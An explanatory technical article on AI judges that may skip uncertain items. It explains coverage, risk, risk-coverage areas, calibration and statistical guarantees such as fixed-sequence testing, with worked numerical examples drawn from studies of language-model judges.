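# Coverage versus reliability when an AI judge may decline to answer

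## What it means for a judge to skip items

A language model used as a judge evaluates what other models have written. Most often it compares two answers to a question and picks the better one. It can also score a single answer or check an answer against a reference solution. Developers use these judgments to rank chatbots, compare versions of a model during development, and produce preference labels for training other models.

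An AI judge ordinarily gives a verdict on every item, even when its choice is close to a guess. A selective judge may skip items, and the verdicts it gives then tend to agree with humans more often, but it judges fewer items. Users have to decide how many skipped items to accept in exchange for higher agreement.

### Why models replace human judges, and where they err

An AI judge is supposed to reproduce human preferences, which are slow and expensive to collect. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2025) opens with the example of judging a million pairs of answers, which is hardly practical for human annotators. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its usual name and an early systematic test. It compared GPT-4's verdicts with some 3,000 votes by experts and 3,000 by members of the public. GPT-4 agreed with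 humans more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another.

The same study described several ways judges go wrong. Researchers had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, showed the two very similar answers to a judge, and then swapped their order. GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%. Verdicts changed mostly because the judges favoured whichever answer came first (position bias). The researchers also took 23 answers that contained a list and padded each one by restating the list in new words. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time (verbosity bias). GPT-4 also approved wrong answers to elementary mathematics problems that it could solve when asked directly. The study had too little data to determine whether judges favour their own writing, though *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional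 Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites several later studies of this self-preference.

Those figures are for judges from 2023. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges, some released as late as March 2026, and found that verbosity bias had almost disappeared under their prompt but position bias had not. An unbiased judge would choose each of the two positions half the time. The small model Qwen 3 8B favoured one position about 69% of the time, GPT-5.4 did so about 58% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 was within half a percentage point of 50%.

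On MT-Bench, a set of expert preferences between chatbot answers, the 21 judges agreed with the human label on 79% to 85% of pairs, close to GPT-4's rate in 2023. On JudgeBench, whose labels record whether an answer is objectively correct, the same judges ranged from 65% to 96%. So the newer models are much better at spotting errors but barely better at matching preferences. Much of the remaining disagreement on MT-Bench probably comes from the labels, because people differ about which answer they prefer and no judge can agree with all of them. For this reason, *PromptOps* (2026) recommends that users compare a judge's agreement with human labels to the agreement among human annotators. If this explanation is right, skipping will still be useful as judges improve, because people will still disagree about some items.

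Wrong verdicts cause further problems when they are used to rank or train models. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) notes that a judge's position bias can reverse the order of two closely matched models on a leaderboard, and that its bias toward longer answers can pass unnoticed into a model trained on its verdicts.

### The selective judge in words and symbols

Write x for an item, for instance a question with two answers, and y for the human label, which is the majority label where several annotators judged the item. The judge's verdict is f(x). Alongside the verdict comes a *confidence score* c(x), a number that should be higher where the judge is more likely to agree with humans. The simplest choice is the probability that the model assigns to its own verdict. The user picks a *threshold* λ, and the *selective judge* follows one rule:

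- if c(x) ≥ λ, accept the verdict f(x);
- if c(x) < λ, skip the item.

Everything else follows from that rule. *Coverage* is the share of items on which the user accepts the judge's verdict. *Agreement* is the share of accepted verdicts that match the human label, and *risk* is the remainder, the error rate among accepted verdicts. The *target* is the agreement that the user demands, written 1 − α, so that α is the highest risk the user will tolerate. In symbols, with P for probability over the items the judge will meet:

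- coverage: φ(λ) = P( c(x) ≥ λ )
- agreement: A(λ) = P( f(x) = y, given that c(x) ≥ λ )
- risk: R(λ) = 1 − A(λ)
- target: A(λ) ≥ 1 − α

On a finite set of items, the probabilities become proportions. Notation varies slightly between papers. Badshah and colleagues, for example, use a score that rises with uncertainty, so their judge accepts items *below* the threshold, and they borrow the term "false discovery rate" for risk.

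Agreement is measured against human labels, which new items do not have. The user therefore needs a *calibration set* of human-labelled items, kept apart from the items to be judged, on which to try out thresholds. Jung and colleagues used 500 labelled pairs in their experiments on summaries and on Chatbot Arena conversations. Setting λ = 0.9 for a 90% target without a calibration set works only if a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of agreement, and the scores language models give are usually too high.

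### One hundred pairs

Suppose a judge compares 100 human-labelled pairs of answers and agrees with the humans on 78. We then rank the pairs from most to least confident and set the threshold at the 60th pair's score. Assuming no ties, the judge answers the top 60 pairs and skips the other 40. Of those 60 verdicts, 54 match the human label.

| | Judge agrees | Judge disagrees | Pairs | Agreement |
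|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 54 | 6 | 60 | 90% |
| Skipped | 24 | 16 | 40 | 60% |
| All | 78 | 22 | 100 | 78% |

If a judge accepts 60 of 100 pairs and six of those verdicts are wrong, its coverage is 60%, its agreement is 90% and its risk is 10%. Risk is defined over accepted items only because dividing the six errors by all 100 pairs would give 6%, and a judge could lower that figure to zero by skipping everything.

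The table's bottom row fixes the relation between the two rows above it. Every agreement belongs either to an accepted pair or to a skipped one, so 78 = 54 + 24. Divide by 100 and write each part as a share of pairs times the agreement within that share:

0.78 = 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.60

The same step works for any judge and any threshold. The probability of agreeing is the probability of agreeing on an accepted item plus the probability of agreeing on a skipped one, and each of these is the size of its group times the agreement inside it. With A_all for overall agreement, A_acc for agreement on accepted items (the A(λ) of the definitions) and A_skip for the agreement the judge would have had on skipped items:

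A_all = φ × A_acc + (1 − φ) × A_skip

Overall agreement is thus an average of accepted and skipped agreement, weighted by coverage. Rearranged, the identity gives the gain from skipping:

A_acc − A_all = (1 − φ) × (A_acc − A_skip)

Here the gain is 12 points, which is 40% of the 30-point gap between the two groups. If the confidence score carried no information, on average there would be no gap, and the judge would skip 40 pairs and still agree on 78% of the rest. The whole gain comes from how well the score separates the pairs the judge gets right from those it gets wrong, because skipping doesn't change which 78 pairs the judge has right.

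The identity also limits the coverage any score can achieve. Agreement of 90% requires at least nine matches for each mismatch, so 78 matches allow at most eight mismatches. Even a score that ranked every match above every mismatch could therefore reach no more than 86% coverage. The judge in the example falls well short of that because it drops 24 matches in order to remove 16 mismatches.

The user decides what to do with the 40 skipped pairs. If human annotators label them, 94 of the 100 final labels match human opinion, and humans have labeled only 40 pairs. A stronger, more expensive model can judge them instead, which is called a *cascade*. The user can also leave them out, but then any average of the accepted verdicts describes only the 60 pairs selected by confidence score, which may differ from the full 100.

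### Another meaning of "coverage"

Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that several selective judges build on, uses "coverage" differently. A conformal predictor returns a set of labels, C(x), instead of a single label, and its coverage is the probability that the set contains the true label, P(y ∈ C(x)). For a choice between answers A and B, the set may hold A, B or both.

The two meanings of coverage can give opposite results for the same predictor. A predictor that returns both labels for every pair has a conformal coverage of 100%, since the true label is always in the set. If a set with both labels counts as a skip, that predictor's selective coverage is zero because it never answers. A method's name doesn't settle which sense its inventors intend. SCOPE, for example, is conformal by construction, but Badshah and colleagues define coverage as the percentage of test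 items that receive a verdict. From here on, "coverage" always has that selective sense.

### From character recognition to language models

The idea predates language models. C. K. Chow studied it in 1957 for machines that read printed characters and returned to it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which presents an optimum rule for refusing to decide and a general relation between error and refusal rates. Chow's rule uses set penalties for an error and a refusal. When those penalties are hard to specify, a user can instead set a target risk and maximize coverage without exceeding it. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, trace this version to work by Pietraszek in 2005 and prove that both versions lead to the same kind of strategy, which accepts an item when its expected error is low enough.

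*Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), separates two reasons for declining to answer. An item may be ambiguous, so that even unlimited training data would not settle its label, or it may be unlike anything in the training data. Both can occur when a judge compares two answers, because people may disagree about which is better, or the answers may be in a style or on a subject that was rare in its training data. A threshold on the judge's own confidence score catches these items only if the score falls below it, which is not guaranteed.

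El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, formally defined coverage and risk and named the trade-off between them. Their theorems assume labels without noise, so that some candidate classifier gets every label right. For a finite set of candidates, they show that a classifier can decline some items, make no errors on the rest, and still answer a guaranteed share. Human preferences don't fit this assumption because two annotators can label the same pair differently, so research on judges has kept the definitions but needed other theorems.

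*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) brought the method close to its present form. It took an already trained network, ranked items by the network's confidence, and used labelled data to find a threshold that meets a risk level the user chooses with high probability. On the photograph collection ImageNet, this guaranteed with 99.9% probability that the correct label would be missing from the network's five best guesses at most 2% of the time, at almost 60% coverage.

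Jung and colleagues (ICLR 2025) replaced the image classifier with a language-model judge and the correct label with the majority human preference. They added a new confidence score and a cascade, and met targets that GPT-4 missed when it had to answer everything. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) extends the approach with a judge that tries a second mode of evaluation on uncertain items before abstaining, and *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends it to more than two candidate answers. Many of the published experiments used judges from 2023 to 2025. Their coverage figures apply to those models, and the cap derived above allows higher coverage for a judge with higher overall agreement.

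### The datasets

The experiments use a few human-labelled datasets. When several people labelled an item, the majority label counts as the human judgment. The Chatbot Arena and Auto-J data that Jung and colleagues used have only one person's label per item, so "agreement with humans" there means agreement with that person.

| Dataset | What an item is | What the human label records |
|---|---|---|
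| TL;DR | A Reddit post with two summaries | Which summary annotators preferred |
| Chatbot Arena | A visitor's own question with replies from two anonymous models | The visitor's vote |
| AlpacaEval | An instruction to a chat assistant with two responses | Which response crowd workers preferred |
| HH-RLHF | A conversation with two possible next replies from an assistant | Which reply is more helpful, or less harmful |
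| MT-Bench | Two models' answers to one of 80 multi-turn questions, from writing to mathematics | Experts' votes, about 3,000 in all |
| RewardBench | A prompt with two answers, from a collection of nearly 3,000 pairs from varied sources | Which answer is the "chosen" one and which the "rejected" |
| Auto-J | A user request with two responses, in a benchmark made for testing judges | Which response is better, or a tie |
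| SummEval | A news article with one machine-written summary | Ratings from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance |

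## How the trade-off is measured

Each confidence threshold gives a judge one coverage value and one agreement rate. To compare confidence scores or pick a threshold, researchers try every threshold and plot the results as a *risk-coverage curve*. Most published measures are either a point on this curve or an area under it.

### A curve from ten items

If we sort ten human-labelled items by the judge's confidence, highest first, its verdicts might be right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong, where "right" means that the verdict matches the human label. As the confidence threshold drops, the judge accepts the first item, then the first two, and so on. The risk at each step is the share of accepted items that the judge got wrong.

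| Coverage | Verdict added | Wrong so far | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | right | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | right | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | right | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | wrong | 1 | 0.25 |
| 50% | right | 1 | 0.20 |
| 60% | right | 1 | 0.17 |
| 70% | wrong | 2 | 0.29 |
| 80% | right | 2 | 0.25 |
| 90% | wrong | 3 | 0.33 |
| 100% | wrong | 4 | 0.40 |

The curve mostly rises with coverage, but between 40% and 60% it falls from 0.25 to 0.17, because every right verdict lowers an average that already contains an error. If R_k is the risk after k items, and e is 1 when the next verdict is wrong and 0 when it is right, then

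R_(k+1) = R_k + (e − R_k) / (k + 1)

On a large set, the error rate among items near the threshold replaces e. The curve rises where that rate is above the risk of the items already accepted and falls where it is below. A fall means that the judge makes errors less often on items near the threshold than on the items it was surer of.

Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, plotted GPT-4's agreement with humans against two common confidence scores and found that agreement did not always rise with confidence. When the small model Llama3-8B judged Chatbot Arena pairs, raising the confidence threshold sometimes lowered the remaining verdicts' agreement with humans.

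Such falls in risk affect the choice of threshold. If the user tolerates a risk of up to 0.20, the table allows coverages of 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 60%, so the user could choose 60%. A user who starts with the surest item and stops at the first violation gets only 30%, because the fourth verdict is wrong and raises the risk at 40% coverage to 0.25. Stopping there is more cautious, since in a small sample a higher coverage may meet the limit by luck. As part of their guarantee, Jung and colleagues stop at the first violation and add an allowance for sampling error.

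### The area under the curve

Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, proposed summarizing the whole curve by the area under it (AURC), which on a finite set is the average of the risks at every coverage:

AURC = (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_n) / n

AURC for the ten items is about 0.19, and lower is better. Franc and colleagues interpret it as an estimate of the risk for a user who picks a coverage level at random.

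The area is hard to interpret without reference points. If the judge's confidence carried no information, the expected risk would be 0.40 at every coverage, and the expected area would also be 0.40. A perfect ordering would put all six right verdicts first and give an area of 0.11. This is above zero because the judge still makes its four errors at full coverage. Geifman and colleagues therefore subtract the perfect area from the measured one and call the difference excess AURC, which is 0.08 here. For large sets they approximate the perfect area by r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r), where r is the risk at full coverage. In their example, an image classifier had a risk of about 0.29 on 10,000 pictures, and the perfect area was 0.048. Accepting only the half it was most confident about reduced the risk to about 0.06.

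*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) uses another rescaling, the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for a random ordering and 1 for a perfect one. For the ten items, the ratio is (0.40 − 0.19) / (0.40 − 0.11), or about 0.74 when calculated from the unrounded values.

Published areas under the risk-coverage curve are often not comparable because conventions differ. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points with straight lines and divides the area by the width of the range. It also warns that pooling the predictions from five test rounds can give a noticeably different area from averaging the five areas. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) plots accuracy instead of risk, so a larger area is better. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage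 Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) shows that small samples also bias the area, though the bias shrinks as the sample grows.

### Confident errors and the generalised curve

AURC depends heavily on the few items at the top of the list. The wrong verdict in fourth place counts toward the risk at every coverage level from 40% up, and it contributes 0.11 of the total AURC of 0.19. If that error came first and the other nine verdicts kept their order, AURC would rise to 0.37, close to the 0.40 of a random ordering.

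Zhou and colleagues derived the exact weight that AURC gives each error. In a large population, an error on an item counts −ln(1 − G) times, where G is the share of items with confidence no higher than that item's. An error at the median confidence counts 0.69 times, one at the 90th percentile 2.3 times, and one at the 99th percentile 4.6 times. The weights average to one, so AURC is the ordinary error rate reweighted toward confident mistakes.

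Ordinary risk is the chance of error given that the judge has accepted the item, which is what a user with a fixed threshold wants to know. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) criticise averaging this risk over all thresholds, because the average can favour a system that is both less accurate and worse at ranking its verdicts by confidence. They replace it with *generalised risk*, the number of wrong accepted verdicts divided by the number of *all* items. At 60% coverage, the ten-item judge accepts six items and gets one wrong, so its generalised risk is 1/10, or 0.10, and its ordinary risk is 1/6, or about 0.17.

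The area under the generalised curve (AUGRC) includes every coverage level from zero to 100%, so a judge cannot improve it by skipping more items, although skipping everything would bring generalised risk to zero at a single threshold. AUGRC equals the probability that a randomly drawn item is both wrong and accepted when the confidence of a second random item is used as the threshold. For the ten items, joining the points with straight lines gives an AUGRC of 0.12. Moving the error from fourth place to first raises it to 0.15, compared with 0.20 for a random ordering.

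The choice of measure affects which confidence scores rank highest. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, and AURC and AUGRC gave different top threes on five of them. On one dataset, AURC favored a system with lower accuracy and a worse ordering. The better system made 446 errors, but four of them were among its most confident predictions and worsened its AURC enough to put it behind. Both systems' confident errors were on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled. AURC should have the same problem with AI judges, because preference labels are also noisy. A few unusual votes on the items where a judge is most confident could decide which confidence score ranks best.

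A user who will accept only the most confident 10% of verdicts cares about errors among those verdicts, and so should read the curve at 10% coverage and ignore the area. AUGRC has begun to appear in work on language models, for example in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026), but AURC remains more common.

### Ordering and calibration

A confidence score can be good in two separate ways. It can rank correct verdicts above wrong ones, and its values can match actual rates of agreement.

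The usual measure of ordering is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is a random ordering and 1 a perfect one. The ten items contain six right and four wrong verdicts, which makes 24 pairs. The right verdict ranks higher in 20 of them, and AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83. For a judge with overall agreement a, Traub and colleagues connect the measures by a formula:

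AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)²

The first term comes from bad ordering and the second from the errors that remain under any ordering. With a = 0.6, the terms are 0.04 and 0.08, so two-thirds of this judge's AUGRC comes from its verdicts and would remain even with a better confidence score.

Calibration concerns the values themselves. Among items with a score of 0.9, a calibrated judge agrees with humans 90% of the time. To compute the *expected calibration error* (ECE), one sorts items into bins by score, takes the gap between average score and actual agreement in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its share of the items:

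ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × | agreement in bin b − average score in bin b |

Suppose the ten scores run from 0.99 down to 0.81 in steps of 0.02, with the top five items in one bin and the bottom five in another. The top bin has an average score of 0.95 and an agreement of 0.80, and the bottom bin has an average score of 0.85 and an agreement of 0.40. The judge is badly overconfident, since its average scores exceed agreement by 0.15 and 0.45, which gives an ECE of 0.30.

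Now replace every score s by 4s − 3. The new scores run from 0.96 down to 0.24, the bins average 0.80 and 0.40, and ECE drops to zero. The order of the items hasn't changed, so neither have the risk-coverage curve, AURC, AUGRC and AUROC. A user who wanted 60% coverage needed a threshold of 0.89 before and needs 0.56 now, and the judge accepts the same six items. The same holds for any rescaling that always gives a higher score a higher value. (ECE also depends on the bins. With ten bins of equal width the rescaled scores would have an ECE of 0.26, mostly because nearly every bin would hold a single item.)

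Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) point out in *Calibrated Selective Classification* that an estimator can be perfectly calibrated and still predict poorly. A judge with 78% agreement that reports 0.78 for every item has an ECE of zero, but no threshold on that score can separate one item from another.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, tested the distinction on image classifiers. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides the model's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities, consistently lowered ECE but left excess AURC nearly unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks changed the order of the items and reduced excess AURC the most. Temperature scaling can reorder items slightly when there are three or more labels, but with only two it preserves their order exactly, because the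 probability of the preferred answer always grows with the difference between the two raw outputs. Temperature scaling therefore does not increase the coverage of a judge that compares pairs at a given risk.

### The ceiling set by perfect ordering

The limit of 86 pairs in the earlier example is one case of a ceiling that holds for any judge. Let a be overall agreement, t the target and φ the coverage. The accepted right verdicts make up at least φ × t of all items if the judge meets the target, and they can't exceed a, the share of right verdicts in the whole set. Hence

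φ × t ≤ a, and so φ ≤ a / t

With 78% agreement and a 90% target, the coverage limit is 0.78 / 0.90, or about 87%. This is slightly above the earlier limit, which had to be a whole number of pairs. For the 79% to 85% agreement that Norman and colleagues measured on MT-Bench, the coverage limit at a 90% target is between 88% and 94%.

Rabanser and Papernot draw the same limit as a curve. With a perfect ordering, agreement is 100% up to a coverage of a, and a / φ at any higher coverage φ. The gap between this curve and the judge's own is the agreement lost at each coverage, and the area between the two curves is the excess AURC. They trace the loss to five sources: inherently unpredictable labels, a model too weak for the task, bad ordering, small samples, and practical faults such as a shift in the data.

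The first of these makes the ceiling optimistic for human preferences. A perfect ordering requires knowing how each vote came out, but a confidence score can at best reflect the odds. If the judge had the same 78% chance of matching the annotator on every pair, the formula would still give 87%. But no score could rank some pairs as more reliable than others, so the achievable coverage at a 90% target would be zero. Real datasets fall between these extremes, with nearly everyone agreeing on some pairs and opinion split almost evenly on others.

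### A cost, a cap or a floor

Chow's version of the trade-off sets a penalty for each skip, and Pietraszek's caps the risk. Franc and colleagues added a third, which sets a minimum coverage and seeks the lowest risk. They proved that it leads to the same form of rule as the other two. The rule ranks items by their chance of error, accepts those below a cut-off and skips those above it. If several items tie at the cut-off, the rule may accept some of them at random.

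The version that is easiest to derive assigns a penalty of 1 to a wrong accepted verdict and a penalty of ε to a skip. Let r(x) be the probability that the verdict on item x is wrong. Accepting the verdict has an expected penalty of r(x), so the judge should accept whenever r(x) < ε. For example, if each skip requires one human label and a wrong verdict does five times as much harm as paying for that label, ε is 0.2.

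When a cap limits the average error rate, the judge can usually accept some items whose individual chance of error is above the cap. Suppose its scores are calibrated and spread evenly between 0.6 and 1, and the target is 90% agreement. With a threshold of 0.8, the accepted items average exactly 90% agreement and the judge covers half the set. A threshold of 0.9 would raise average agreement to 95% but reduce coverage to a quarter. The judge can accept items with a 20% chance of error under a 10% cap because the items with higher scores bring the average error down.

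A floor of 50% coverage leads to the same threshold of 0.8, as does a cost of 0.2 per skip. The three versions are different ways of choosing one point on one curve. They differ in what the user has to know:

- With a cost, the cut-off is the cost itself, but the judge needs calibrated scores to apply it.
- With a cap, the user needs human labels to find the cut-off.
- With a floor, the user needs only the scores, since half the items lie above the median whatever their labels. Labels are still necessary to learn what agreement results.

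When the user sets a cap on the error rate or a floor on coverage, only the ordering of the confidence scores matters. A user who finds the threshold on labelled data can therefore ignore expected calibration error (ECE), but it still matters to a user who applies Chow's rule directly.

### Which number suits which user

Most people who run a judge have one threshold in mind, so a measure at a single point is more useful to them than an area. *Coverage at a fixed target* suits a user who needs a certain level of agreement. At a target of 80% agreement, the ten-item judge covers 60% of items. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which applies the method to identifying molecules, reports this coverage for several targets and checks that the risk on fresh data stays within each limit. *Agreement at a fixed coverage* suits a user who can pay for human labels on, say, a fifth of the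 items. At 80% coverage, the ten-item judge agrees with humans on 75% of accepted items. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports the corresponding risks at 80% and 90% coverage alongside AURC.

Both numbers come from one sample, and a threshold that meets the target on that sample may miss it on another. Jung and colleagues therefore split their data at random into calibration and test items 1,000 times. Each time, they chose a threshold on the calibration items and checked whether agreement on the test items reached the target. The share of splits in which it did is the *guarantee success rate*. With an error level of 0.1, one would hope for a rate of at least 90%. This is an inexact check, because the guarantee concerns agreement over all items the judge might meet, while each test covers a finite number. A threshold whose true agreement is right at the target will miss it in a good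 share of splits by chance.

A success rate is hard to interpret without the coverage. Jin and colleagues compared two confidence scores on HH-RLHF, with an 85% target, using the same series of three judges. When the judges used the model's own probability as confidence, they covered 58.6% of items and met the target in none of 1,000 splits. With a confidence score trained for the purpose, they covered 36.9% of items and met the target in 51.6% of splits. Comparing coverage alone would make the first method look much better.

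The success rate also treats a miss of a tenth of a point the same as a miss of ten points. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) measures the average distance between the risk a user asks for and the risk that results, over a range of targets. This captures the size of a miss, but it also counts a result safer than requested as an error.

| What the user wants | Number to read | Ten-item example |
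|---|---|---|
| A stated agreement and as many verdicts as possible | Coverage at the target, with the guarantee success rate | 60% at a target of 80% |
| The best use of a fixed labelling budget | Agreement at the coverage that remains | 75% at 80% coverage |
| A better confidence score for an existing judge | AUROC | 0.83 |
| A better judge and score together, for unknown uses | AUGRC, or AURC to compare with older work | 0.12, or 0.19 |
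| Scores that people can read as probabilities | ECE | 0.30 before rescaling, 0 after |

### Comparisons at unequal coverage

*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how single scores mislead. One model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of them right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. Counted over all questions, the first has far fewer wrong answers (0.05% against 8%) and the second has far more right ones (72% against 4.95%). Neither comparison shows which model is better at choosing when to skip, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

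Accuracy over all questions counts a skipped question as a wrong answer, while the rate of wrong answers counts it as a right one, so a model can lower that rate by skipping questions at random. Accuracy over answered questions avoids this problem but doesn't show how many questions the model skipped. Zhang and colleagues compare two systems by adjusting one system's threshold until both have the same coverage, and then comparing their risks.

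At equal coverage, one system may have lower risk than another because it gives better answers or because it chooses better which answers to withhold. Zhang and colleagues break risk down into these two parts. For a judge whose verdicts stay fixed, their formula is another form of the earlier identity for accepted and skipped agreement.

Zhang and colleagues used the full breakdown to compare TruthRL, which trains a model to abstain, with a plain confidence threshold on the untrained model. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, 84.3% of the answers TruthRL withheld would have been wrong, compared with 84.6% for the threshold using the strongest confidence score. TruthRL still had the lower risk on average, because its training made the model answer more questions correctly.

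## Mathematical guarantees that a target will be met

A judge that reaches 90% agreement on its calibration set may fall below that rate on new items. Two methods add a safety margin to account for this. Jung and colleagues test each threshold with an exact bound on the risk, and their guarantee holds for most calibration sets, whatever confidence score the judge uses. SCOPE, the method of Badshah and colleagues, can accept more verdicts on the same evidence, but it is designed to meet the target only on average over calibration sets. The proof of SCOPE's guarantee contains an error, and a simple example shows that the guarantee can fail.

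### Why a threshold that just meets the target often misses it

Suppose a user wants 90% agreement and tries a threshold whose true risk, over all the items the judge might be given, is 12%. If the threshold accepts 100 calibration items, the judge will make 12 errors among them on average, but the number varies between calibration sets. In about one set in three, the judge makes 10 errors or fewer, so the threshold seems to meet the target.

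Users make this worse by trying many thresholds and keeping the most lenient one that passes. If several thresholds are slightly too lenient, only one has to pass by luck for the user to choose a threshold that is too lenient. The chosen threshold has an observed risk just under the limit, and its true risk is about as likely to be above the limit as below it. When Jung and colleagues chose thresholds for GPT-4 this way, agreement on the test items reached the target in only about half of the splits.

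The remedy is to require an observed risk somewhat below the limit. The margin should shrink as the judge accepts more calibration items, because a larger sample gives a better estimate of the true risk.

### An exact bound on the risk

For a fixed threshold λ, let n be the number of accepted calibration items and k the number of errors among them. If the calibration items are independent draws from the same source as future items, each accepted verdict is wrong with probability R, the true risk at λ. Then k follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability R.

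The user knows n and k and wants an upper limit on R. Jung and colleagues use the exact bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. It is the largest risk at which so few errors would still have a probability of at least δ:

R⁺ = the largest R for which P( Bin(n, R) ≤ k ) ≥ δ

Here Bin(n, R) is a binomial count. R⁺ falls below the true risk only if the judge made so few errors that a count that low had a probability below δ at the true risk. By definition, this happens in at most a share δ of calibration sets, so R⁺ is at or above the true risk with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds for any sample size and doesn't require a normal approximation.

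In the earlier example, six of the 60 accepted pairs were errors, an observed risk of 10%. With δ = 0.10, the upper bound on the risk is about 17%, so a user who had fixed the example's threshold in advance could claim only 83% agreement.

When there are no errors at all, the formula is short. The chance of n right verdicts in a row is (1 − R)ⁿ, and setting this equal to δ gives

R⁺ = 1 − δ^(1/n)

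For a bound of 10% or less, n must be large enough that 0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.10. Since 0.9²¹ is 0.109 and 0.9²² is 0.098, the judge needs 22 accepted items without an error.

A threshold passes exactly when P( Bin(n, α) ≤ k ) ≤ δ. This is equivalent to R⁺ ≤ α, so the user doesn't have to compute R⁺. The probability, called a p-value, is the chance that a judge whose risk was exactly α would make k or fewer errors.

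### Testing from strict to lenient

The bound holds for one threshold that the user picked in advance. To choose among many thresholds, Jung and colleagues use *fixed-sequence testing*, which Bauer described for clinical trials in 1991:

1. List the thresholds from strict to lenient before looking at the calibration labels, for instance 0.999, 0.998 and so on.
2. Test the strictest threshold with the exact bound.
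3. If R⁺ ≤ α, move on to the next threshold.
4. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

Here is an invented run with a 90% target and δ = 0.10. The fifth column gives the p-value, which must be at most 0.10.

| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Observed risk | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 0.01 | passes |
| 0.90 | 120 | 5 | 4.2% | 0.02 | passes |
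| 0.85 | 180 | 12 | 6.7% | 0.08 | passes, chosen |
| 0.80 | 240 | 19 | 7.9% | 0.17 | fails, stop |
| 0.75 | 300 | 21 | 7.0% | 0.05 | never tested |

The user ends up with a threshold of 0.85. At 0.80 the observed risk is still under 10%, but 19 errors in 240 are too many to rule out a true risk above the limit. The threshold of 0.75 would have passed if tested on its own, but the procedure stops at 0.80.

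Because the procedure stops at the first failure, δ needs no correction for the number of thresholds. A threshold is bad if its true risk is above α. If the first bad threshold on the list fails its test, the procedure stops before reaching any other bad one. It can therefore choose a bad threshold only if that first one passes, which happens with probability at most δ.

The usual alternative is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ among all the thresholds and lets the user pick any that pass. With 1,000 thresholds and δ = 0.10, each test runs at level 0.0001. A threshold with no errors then needs 88 accepted items to pass, four times as many as in fixed-sequence testing.

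The theorem of Jung and colleagues states the result. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the chosen threshold λ̂ satisfies

P( f(x) = y, given that c(x) ≥ λ̂ ) ≥ 1 − α

The probability inside the formula is agreement on new items, while δ is the maximum chance of drawing a calibration set whose threshold misses the target. If many users each drew their own calibration set with δ = 0.10, at least nine in ten could expect a threshold that meets the target, but none could tell from the calibration data alone whether theirs did. The theorem covers accepted items as a whole, so agreement on a single subject, such as mathematics questions, may fall below the target.

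The proof in the appendix of Jung and colleagues is incomplete as printed. It shows that the bound holds at a fixed threshold, then applies it to a threshold that the procedure chose using the data, where the bound doesn't automatically hold. The argument about the first bad threshold supplies the missing step, so the theorem holds for a single judge.

The procedure can also stop too soon at the start of the list. A threshold of 0.999 may accept only five calibration items, and the upper bound on the error rate is then 37% even if the judge gets all five right. Taken literally, the procedure stops there and the judge skips every item. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) avoids this in its image classification example by dropping every threshold that accepts fewer than 25 calibration items. Strictly speaking, the proof doesn't allow this, because the start of the list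 then depends on the calibration data. A user can avoid the problem by counting accepted items in a separate sample, which needs confidence scores but no human labels.

### Whether confidence has to be monotone

A confidence score is monotone if raising the threshold never raises the risk. Jin and colleagues call monotonicity a key assumption of the guarantee and show that real confidence scores violate it. Jung and colleagues can be read as making this assumption, because they introduce fixed-sequence testing by saying that near-monotone risk allows them to use it.

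The proof doesn't need the assumption. It concerns only the first bad threshold on the list, so the later ones may be good or bad in any pattern. *Learn then Test* states, "Any ordering leads to valid error control", provided the user chooses the order without looking at the calibration data. *When to Forget* (2026), which uses the same kind of test to control how a long-running AI agent edits its context, also notes that risk and coverage need not be monotone across its list of thresholds.

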